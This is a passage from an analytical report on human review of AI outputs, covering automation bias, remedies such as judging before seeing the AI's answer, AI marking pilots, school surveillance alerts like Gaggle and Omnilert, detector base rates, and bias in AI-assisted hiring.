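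Gaube and colleagues respond more constructively, treating oversight as one layer of a larger system of risk management. They consider it effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they agree that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. On this view, a policy that requires a reviewer but never measures the results does not ensure effective oversight, which is close to what Green says.

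These replies show that human review can work, but they don't weaken Green's demand for evidence that a particular review does. The main laws on human review don't require such evidence, because they regulate the conditions of review and not its error rate.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Of the common remedies, having reviewers check the material themselves before they see the computer's output has the best evidence. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw a computer's cues from the start with people who searched the image first and saw the cues afterwards. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, so they were better at detecting cancers and not just more willing to report them.

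*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews similar measures, known as cognitive forcing, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. It concludes that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing measures reduced bias. The measures did worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

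Asking reviewers to judge the work before they see the AI's answer takes extra time. A deployer can limit this by asking for only a rough judgement, such as a degree band for an essay or "interview" or "reject" for an applicant. The reviewer should record that judgement before the AI's answer appears, because someone who only promises to judge first can easily look at the answer.

### Showing the evidence

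Explanations from an AI system often make reviewers more likely to miss its errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

Showing reviewers the evidence for an AI's output helps when it makes checking quicker than doing the task afresh. Across five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when this was true. A maths marker can quickly check a note that a student dropped a minus sign in the third line, but a marker told that an essay "shows limited critical engagement" still has to read the whole essay. An employer could link each claim about an applicant to the sentence in the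 CV that supports it, and hide the overall score until the recruiter has decided. The five studies support this arrangement only indirectly, since they tested adding explanations to an answer, not withholding the answer.

A warning about which answers to doubt may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points.

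This result probably overstates how well the method works. Other models can spot an error that a researcher planted in one model's answer, but they are much less likely to spot one that they would make themselves. The three models that marked British psychology essays often erred in the same direction. A shared error would get a green light, which might make reviewers even less likely to question it. Half of the cases also contained errors, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see.

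### Requiring a reason

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance. The measures that worked best were also the ones people found most frustrating and cumbersome. That frustration matters more at work than in a laboratory, because staff who do the same check hundreds of times will look for shortcuts, such as pasting in a standard sentence.

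Many organisations require a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI. Because people tend to avoid extra effort, this rule will probably discourage overrides and lower the hit rate. It makes sense if reviewers spoil too many good outputs. If they miss too many errors, the deployer should also require reasons for approvals, perhaps for a random tenth of them to keep the work manageable. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let users accept suggestions in a batch, and removing that option would be a simpler first step.

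### Limiting caseload and rotating staff

The argument for limiting caseload is mostly arithmetic, as with the clerk who had 90 seconds for each rejection. A deployer can time a few careful reviewers and cap the caseload at the number of cases they can review properly in a day. None of the experiments above tested a cap, so they don't show whether reviewers would catch more errors per case at 40 cases a day than at 60.

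Rotation has weaker support. It may relieve boredom, but a fresh reviewer who meets the same rare errors will probably develop the same high threshold for reporting them. Rotating people through work with more errors would be more promising. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report targets in the work that followed, where targets were rare. An exam board could give its reviewers a short practice batch each morning in which half the marks are wrong, and tell them how they did. It would also have to watch the false-alarm rate, because a lower threshold makes reviewers more likely to flag correct marks too.

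### The Jisc marking pilot

In 2025 Jisc, which supports the use of technology in British colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* says that educators and students from 38 institutions took part, using Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Another strand covered general tools such as ChatGPT. Jisc set few rules, but it required a person to oversee any AI marking or feedback on students' work.

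According to Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, the AI's feedback on students' work could steer educators because it looked like a complete evaluation. Educators might also skim the work and the feedback and click "next". Jisc first put this down to a lack of diligence, but came to see a logic in it. The institutions were using AI to reduce workload, so staff expected to be able to trust it. If they checked everything thoroughly, they would save little or no time.

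In the remedy that emerged, the educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. The educator then reviews the AI's draft and gives the tool notes on both the work and the draft, which it uses to write a second draft. To save time, the educator concentrates on the overall quality of the work and a few features that stand out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed comments. This applies the best-supported remedy, but an educator who has thought only about overall quality has no independent view of the AI's comments on individual criteria, and may well accept them as they stand.

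Graide suggests comments that the educator has already made on similar work, and it doesn't use a large language model. Checking whether a comment fits is probably easier when the educator wrote it.

The pilot drew its findings from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations, so it identified problems staff noticed but did not measure how often they missed errors or how much time they saved. Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, told Times Higher Education (*Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026) that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback rather than time saved. That is a reasonable aim, but the pilot has not shown that a university can cut marking hours by buying such a tool.

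### The Brussels mathematics tests

A study at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel did measure time. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, used GPT-5.1 on six short handwritten tests in two undergraduate courses. Together the tests could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20. The process had four steps:

1. Staff wrote a full solution and a detailed grading key, which gave about two or three points out of ten for each step.
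2. Software scanned the answers and removed the students' identities.
3. GPT-5.1 graded each answer five times, and the highest of the five became the provisional grade.
4. A person looked at every answer with its provisional grade and the AI's reasoning, and accepted or overruled the grade.

Six experienced graders marked questions with and without the AI to measure how much time it saved. The comparison covered six questions from three of the tests, with 30 answers to each. Grading with the AI took 23.3% less time on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 40.5%. (The paper's introduction gives 16%, but its abstract and results give about 23%.) Two of the graders were slower with the AI when they used it at the start of the study.

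The timing excluded writing and refining the grading keys, which the researchers found especially demanding. If marking 300 answers by hand takes five hours, a 23.3% saving is 70 minutes, and a detailed key could easily take longer than that to get right. The method is more likely to save time overall in large courses or where staff reuse questions.

The grades agreed about as well as those of two people marking by hand, and sometimes better. But the graders could see the AI's provisional grade, so some of this agreement comes from anchoring. With the AI, the typical gap between a grader and the model shrank, but a few large differences kept the average gap about the same. In about 3% of comparisons, the gap was larger than any between two people marking by hand. The graders clearly overruled some bad grades, but the study included no planted errors, so we don't know how many other bad grades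 they accepted.

The researchers also looked for a way to send only doubtful answers to a person. They checked how much the model's five grades varied but found no threshold that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation, so a person still had to check everything. Taking the highest of the five grades is another reason to check everything, because it makes errors in the student's favour more likely and students have little reason to report those.

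### Reviewing as a job

A reviewer can have knowledge, evidence and authority and still not want to do the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an account by Sterz and colleagues in which effective oversight also requires self-control, which a tired person may lack, and the motivation to do the job properly. The laws on human review contain little about self-control or motivation.

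Faas and colleagues gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI system had marked, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again. They found this slow and frustrating, and soon wanted to concentrate on a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students just short of a pass. One participant felt bad about taking away points that the AI had awarded. A reviewer who feels this way will be less ready to correct generous errors than harsh ones, whatever the mark scheme requires. Some proposed a screen with a button to change a grade but none to accept one, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to mark everything again.

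*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a German university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each gave feedback on at least five a week. They could manage the workload but found it repetitive, boring and "like a chore". They were most troubled that they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the period it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to judge the feedback's quality before letting it affect students.

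After two months the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had said. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing best. They still doubted that their work had much effect, and the researchers concluded that no interface can fix this if reviewers' corrections rarely reach the system.

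The study measured how eight people felt about the work, not how many errors they caught, and they had only about three weeks with the new features. The most popular feature, the filter, might even make review less thorough. Tutors valued it because it let them pick the most stimulating conversations, but a dull conversation can contain a serious mistake. A deployer could let reviewers choose part of their work and assign the rest at random.

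The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a fault in one conversation and as the right approach in another. Without an agreed standard for which outputs are wrong, nobody can count hits or false alarms. The researchers argue that the teaching team or the deployer has to set that standard, because otherwise the decision falls to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

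## Checking AI alerts about students

Schools and universities also use AI to scan pupils' writing for signs of self-harm or violence, estimate whether an essay is AI-written, and search camera footage for guns. When the software raises an alert, an official has to decide whether to act on it. Wrongly accepting an alert can lead to a misconduct case or bring armed police, which is more serious than the marks a student loses when a lecturer wrongly accepts an AI's mark. Ignoring a true alert can be even worse, and the official may have only minutes to decide.

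### From the software to the school

Gaggle, an American company, monitors the school accounts of about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes what happens to its alerts. An algorithm runs day and night, scanning what students type or search on school devices, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. If it detects a possible sign of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to a Gaggle content moderator. The moderator dismisses the flag or alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. A counsellor or principal then decides whether to speak to the student, contact the parents, call the police or do nothing. Gaggle says its moderators are trained safety professionals, but according to the AI Incident Database, students suing one district allege that outside contractors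 do the work.

The moderator reads the message without knowing the student. A school official can find out more, but may have little freedom to use that information. In August 2023, a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican replied in an online chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says she spent the night in a cell (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). A new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which discouraged officials from dismissing the message as a joke. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated it as "a teachable moment".

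Companies that provide detectors of AI-written work usually don't have a moderator check the alerts. At Australian Catholic University (ACU), which used Turnitin's detector until March 2025, the lecturer saw a percentage and some highlighted passages and decided whether to refer the student. After a referral, according to ACU, an academic integrity officer looks for evidence of misconduct and, if they find any, opens a full investigation and contacts the student. Very serious cases go to a committee of the dean and at least two other staff. ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters* excludes anyone who took part in the referral or investigation from this committee.

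Exam proctoring software records a student's webcam, microphone and screen, and flags events such as a second voice or a long look away from the screen. Some providers have staff watch the exam live or review the recording first. The university then decides whether the student cheated, often from a short clip that can't show whether someone staring at the wall was reading notes or thinking.

In Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert's software searches footage from thousands of school cameras for guns. According to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), Omnilert's moderators check what the software flags and forward some of it to the school district. The district's central safety staff then validate or cancel each alert. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), those staff call the police only if they validate the alert.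 Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

| | Account monitoring (Gaggle) | AI-writing detection (Turnitin at ACU) | Weapon detection (Omnilert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | Screenshot of the text or image | Percentage and highlighted passages | Video and an enlarged image |
| What the provider's moderator may decide | Dismiss, alert the school, or phone it | No moderator | Dismiss or forward |
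| What the school or university may decide | Dismiss, talk to the student, call parents or police | Lecturer: whether to refer. Integrity officer: whether to investigate | Validate or cancel |
| The most serious result | Arrest or involuntary hospitalisation | A finding of misconduct | Armed police response |

### Why so many flags are wrong

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 essays, catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 100 essays are AI-written, it flags 80 of those and 18 of the other 900, so 18 of its 98 flags are wrong. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 16 of those and about 20 of the other 980, so about 20 of its 36 flags are wrong.

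| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 55% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 83% |

In general, if b is the share of essays that are AI-written (the base rate), h the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other essays it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are wrong = f × (1 − b) ÷ [f × (1 − b) + h × b].

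A 2% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that a flagged student is 98% likely to be guilty. The percentage on a detector's report isn't the chance of guilt either. Turnitin's figure, for example, is the share of the text that the tool attributes to AI.

Universities don't know their base rate. *More than half of Australian university students use AI* (Shukur, 2026) reports Turnitin's July 2026 estimate that more than half of Australian university assignments involve some AI. If half of all essays were AI-written, only 2% of the flags in this example would be wrong. But a student who used AI to plan an essay hasn't necessarily handed in AI-written text, and many courses allow some use. A flag can therefore correctly identify AI-written text without showing misconduct.

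False alarms also add up over a degree. If errors are independent and each honest essay has a 2% chance of a false flag, a student who writes 20 has about a one in three chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students whose natural style resembles a language model's, so most students face a lower risk and a few face a much higher one.

### What further evidence has to add

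If 20 essays in 1,000 are AI-written, the odds that a given essay is AI-written are 1 to 49 before any flag. The detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 2% of others, so a flag multiplies the odds by 40, making them 40 to 49, or a probability of about 45%. If the reviewer then finds something that is 20 times as common in AI-written essays as in others, and is unrelated to why the detector raised the flag, the odds become 800 to 49, or about 94%.

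Running the essay through a second, similar detector rarely adds this much, because both respond to much the same features of the prose. If the second detector flags 15 of the 16 AI-written essays and 15 of the 20 honest ones, half of the remaining accusations are false. But each student still accused now has two reports against them, which will look like strong corroboration to a busy panel.

To check an alert, a reviewer needs evidence beyond the style of the finished text, such as drafts, the document's editing history, or the student's explanation of the argument and choice of sources. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* tells staff not to refer a student because of the detector's flag alone. It also lists other signs of AI use, some stronger than others. Invented references are good evidence, because a reviewer can check whether a source exists and honest students seldom make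 one up. A very short editing time is weaker evidence, since the student may have written the essay in another program and pasted it in. An absence of typing errors, also on the list, could just as easily be the result of a spellchecker.

The reviewer should look equally hard for evidence that could clear the student, such as a draft that grows over two weeks. Missing drafts prove little if nobody told students to keep them. The same approach works for other alerts. The rest of a chat may show that a threat was a joke, the teacher can say whether a violent story was homework, and a few more seconds of video may show what someone is holding.

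### Misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that, according to internal documents, ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated" but hasn't said how many students it wrongly accused. It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. If there were 6,000 referrals, it dismissed about 1,500, though not all of those concerned AI, and a dismissal may just mean that the evidence was too weak.

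ACU also says it immediately dismissed any case that rested solely on Turnitin's detector. But emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay the tool rated 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, in effect asking them to disprove accusations that staff lacked the evidence to support. The university says it has stopped asking for these records.

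A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on one. She was penalized even though no tribunal had found against her. The university admits that investigations were sometimes too slow, and in one letter to a student it blamed the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. The delays were predictable, because at three hours per case, 6,000 referrals would take 18,000 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year. A university that can't staff its investigations should refer fewer cases, and it could have an officer examine the evidence before anything appears on the student's record.

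Internal documents show that ACU knew of problems with the detector for more than a year before it dropped it.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged a gun, with a probability of 90% according to a later lawsuit, and the company's moderators forwarded the alert. The district gives this timeline:

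- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two district safety officials and a police representative reviewed the images and cancelled it.
- 7:17: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23: the first police officer arrived.

According to the students' complaint, eight officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched all four boys (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The officers had not seen the cancellation.

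Omnilert's moderators let the error through. The district's reviewers caught it within two minutes, but the principal did not learn of their decision. The state's education inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which could hide the cancellation message, according to The Banner's coverage of the inspector general's report. Fifteen people received the alert. The principal had no role in validating it, but had an alarming picture and a police officer's number. Anyone in that position can end up reviewing the alert themselves, without the training or the latest information.

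The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The district accepted these recommendations and retrained its administrators, but training helps only if people remember it in an emergency. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. That would have worked despite the principal's mistake. The district could also tell principals only about validated alerts. In a real shooting, this might delay a principal's warning by a minute or two, so it makes sense only if central staff always respond quickly.

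The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a ban on the system until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations. Omnilert says its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review.

The lawsuit alleges that over 99% of the district's alerts were false. The inspector general's more precise figures show that Omnilert's moderators filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required police notification. So fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the software's flags warranted a call to the police. As Matthews points out, some of the other alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Guns in schools are also so rare that almost any detector would have a high proportion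 of false alerts. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that a similar system in another district identified six real firearms. But a low threshold for alerts doesn't guarantee that the software finds every gun. A student injured by a gunman at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software missed the weapon.

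The inspector general found no evidence that the software had flagged Allen because he is Black, noting that it analyzes objects, not race. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and comparing false-alarm rates across groups would test for that. Allen's grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software can't answer.

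### What officials in Lawrence found

Lawrence, Kansas, has some of the best public data on Gaggle, because the district recorded what its officials decided. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis that Lurye reports. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

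Two false alarms for each useful alert may be acceptable if a counsellor only has to read a paragraph and close it. The older filter in Lawrence was far worse, producing 546,572 keyword detections after Gaggle's launch, most of them false, a district official said in Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*. False alarms do more harm when the software acts before anyone checks. After Gaggle flagged a photography class's work for nudity, the software automatically removed the photos from the students' online storage, and the principal's office called the students in. Only those with backups could show that it was a false alarm, because the deletion had removed the evidence a reviewer would need. A school could instead lock a flagged file until someone has looked at it.

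The figures don't show how many students in danger the software missed, or how many of the alerts deemed non-issues were real problems. They also don't show whether officials became less attentive as false alarms piled up, which tends to happen when people search for rare targets.

Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. A jury trial is set for January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). In summer 2026, a federal judge ordered the district to pay over $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had broken the state's open records law. The records concerned the district's unannounced switch from Gaggle to a similar product, ManagedMethods.

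### Whether monitoring keeps students safe

Monitoring can reveal distress that nobody else has noticed. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that an alert makes it possible to help. The counsellor receives three or four alerts a month, and the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases. In the Seattle area, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately wrote messages that staff would see. Most staff in a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, found Gaggle helpful.

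These accounts, though anecdotal, are credible evidence that alerts sometimes lead to help. They don't show how often a friend, parent or teacher would have noticed anyway, or how many students hide their feelings because they know the school is reading what they write. The Vancouver counsellor says students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some may have saved a life, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center says many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. A count of interventions may therefore include harm as well as benefit, so it doesn't settle whether the alerts help students.

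Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring lowers suicide or violence, and they cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. A single district is unlikely to produce better evidence. Vancouver has about 22,000 students, so at an assumed rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 students a year, it would expect about two a year, too few to reveal any effect. Among Gaggle's 6 million students, the same rate would mean about 600 a year. That would be enough to detect a substantial fall by comparing districts that adopted monitoring at different times.

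Vancouver's three-year monitoring contract cost $328,036, roughly as much as one extra counsellor, so schools could consider hiring a counsellor instead. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, argues that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors to respond.

### Privacy

Human review protects students from some of the software's mistakes, but it means more people read their private writing. In one year Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 Vancouver students, about 10% of the district. The district then accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, including writing about depression and eating disorders. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about their gender identity, so the alerts may have outed them to school officials. Durham stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had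 led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family.

The reporters could open the files because Gaggle's links needed no password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly from their phones at night. Keeping staff logged in on registered phones might be nearly as fast and leave students' files less exposed. Schools can also send self-harm alerts only to a counsellor, and tell the counsellor not to share anything about a student's sexuality unless the emergency requires it. A reviewer needs context to recognise a joke or a short story, so it is better for one trained person to read enough to decide than for ten people to see a fragment.

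### When no one is on duty

Gaggle scans around the clock, but schools are closed for most of the week. If a moderator sees imminent danger and nobody at the school answers the phone, Gaggle may in rare instances ask the police to make a welfare check. Someone who has seen a screenshot but never met the student then decides whether to send an officer to the student's home. At Kenwood, too, the call went to the local precinct because it was after hours. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

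A school that monitors at night needs a named person on call and a backup in case that person doesn't answer. Both need access to the text or video surrounding the flagged material, parents' phone numbers, and a direct line to the police dispatcher to make or cancel a call. For self-harm alerts, they should also know how to reach a mental health crisis team, which may be a better first call than the police. The school should test this arrangement with an unannounced call late on a Saturday. If it can't staff a rota, it should agree with the provider which alerts can wait until morning and who handles the rest. It should also tell parents and students that nobody at the school reads alerts overnight.

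## Reviewing AI recommendations on job applicants and insurance claims

A recruiter may never open a low-scoring job application, since nothing prompts them to check it the way an alert about a student prompts a school official. Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale, because a computer can mark thousands of claims for denial in the time a doctor needs to read one.

### From application to rejection

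An online job application typically goes through four steps:

1. Screening: software rejects applicants who fail a fixed requirement, such as a driving licence.
2. Ranking: a model compares each remaining CV with the job description and gives it a score. One method turns both texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.
3. Review: a recruiter opens files from the top of the list until there are enough people to interview.
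4. Rejection: the recruiter closes the vacancy, and the system emails everyone else.

Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants who passed the screening. The recruiter reviews the top 50 files, which takes about four hours at five minutes each, and invites ten people. If 60 of the 1,000 would be excellent at the job and the software puts 30 of them in the top 50, the recruiter will probably be impressed, because 60% of the applicants they review are excellent. But the other 30 excellent applicants are among the 950 whose files the recruiter never opens, so reading the top 50 more carefully won't find them. The only rejected applicants the recruiter has reviewed are the 40 in the top 50 who weren't invited.

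The same recruiter can treat everyone they see fairly and still produce a biased result:

| | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | |
| In the software's top 50 | 14 (3.5%) | 36 (6%) | 58% |
| Invited, as a share of files opened | 3 (21%) | 7 (19%) | 110% |
| Invited, as a share of applicants | 3 (0.75%) | 7 (1.2%) | 64% |

As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). The recruiter slightly favoured women among the files they opened, but the ranking brought the final ratio down to 64%. A single vacancy proves little, since a ranking that ignored gender would put 14 or fewer women in the top 50 about one time in 20. If the pattern continued over 20 vacancies, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

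The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Those organisations could include some whose recruiters reject applicants in bulk without opening their files.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Opening every file would help only if recruiters corrected the software's bias when they saw it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with professionals in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). These people had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which stood in for job performance. They also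 received a small sum that tripled and chose how much to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results from each applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

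Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, some had advice from the fair AI, and some had advice from the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

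The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias. But the generic AI favoured the man whenever a man and a woman competed, and even this weak influence was enough to reverse the professionals' preference for women.

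Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, even the generic one, so resisting its bias could cost them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

The experiment was artificial because the professionals saw six facts about each applicant but no CV or references, which might have given them a reason to disagree with the AI. Reviewers with a full file might do better.

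### The University of Washington's experiment

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that people copied the AI much more closely. They gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The CVs indicated race through names and memberships of student and ethnic associations. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

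Each participant chose once without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on three real language models. When these models ranked CVs, white men took 61% to 84% of the places in the top tenth, depending on the type of job and the group they competed with.

Participants had to choose three people, so every valid choice included two men from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the statistical model predicts that participants would choose two white men.

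| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white men | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white men | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

These figures exaggerate the effect on each candidate, because even a choice that favours white men includes one man from the other group. When 75% of choices favour white men, a white candidate has an 87.5% chance of an interview and a candidate from the other group has a 62.5% chance. The second figure is 71% of the first, which is still below the 80% guideline.

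Participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still influenced by some of them. According to the university's summary, bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task intended to reveal unconscious bias. But none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant in the paper, so an employer shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

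The main limitation is that the four candidates were equally good. Following the AI did not lower the quality of the shortlist, so participants may have used it simply to break a tie. We can't tell from the results whether people would reject a clearly better candidate on the AI's advice. Still, near-ties are common when hundreds of people apply, and a bias that decides most of them can exclude many people. Another limitation is that the participants were paid online workers, not recruiters doing their own job.

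### Human review as a safeguard against discrimination

The professionals often ignored the AI and the online participants usually copied it, but in both experiments a biased system led to biased choices. Having a human reviewer is therefore not evidence that an employer's hiring is fair.

Reviewers can rarely detect discrimination from a single application. A recruiter who sees a low score for a qualified woman can't tell whether the software scores women too low in general or whether other applicants were better. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, adds that reviewers may have no agreed standard for an unbiased outcome to compare a decision with. The provider may have built the system around one idea of fairness while the employer holds another.

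A less biased AI system helps, but the reviewer can put bias back in. The deployer therefore has to measure bias in the final decisions as well as in the AI's recommendations. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and setting guidelines on when to override the AI. It also suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

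### How people decide without AI

Removing the AI wouldn't remove discrimination. In a 2004 American experiment cited by Wilson and colleagues, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kaya and Bogers cite research on a recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters.

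People are also inconsistent. When the Joint Research Centre asked its professionals what they looked for, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, so an applicant's chances could depend on who reviewed the application. An AI system applies the same model to everyone, so a deployer can test it on thousands of cases and correct a bias once. As in marking, though, an uncorrected bias affects everyone the system assesses, possibly at many employers.

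Kaya and Bogers provide the best evidence that people and AI can be fairer together than alone. They studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could look at a list of candidates recommended by AI before searching a database of over 180,000 CVs, or skip the list. The recruiters' own searches were fairer to men and women than the AI's list. Results were fairest when recruiters looked at the AI's list first and then searched for more candidates.

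Unlike the employer in the worked example, Jobindex let its recruiters find people the AI had not recommended, and they viewed about 106 CVs per job on average. Its portal also hid candidates' names, photos and gender. These two differences may explain much of the good result. The recruiters also chose when to use the AI's list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from the jobs where they didn't. The study measured whom recruiters contacted, not who got the job. One of its two researchers works for Jobindex.

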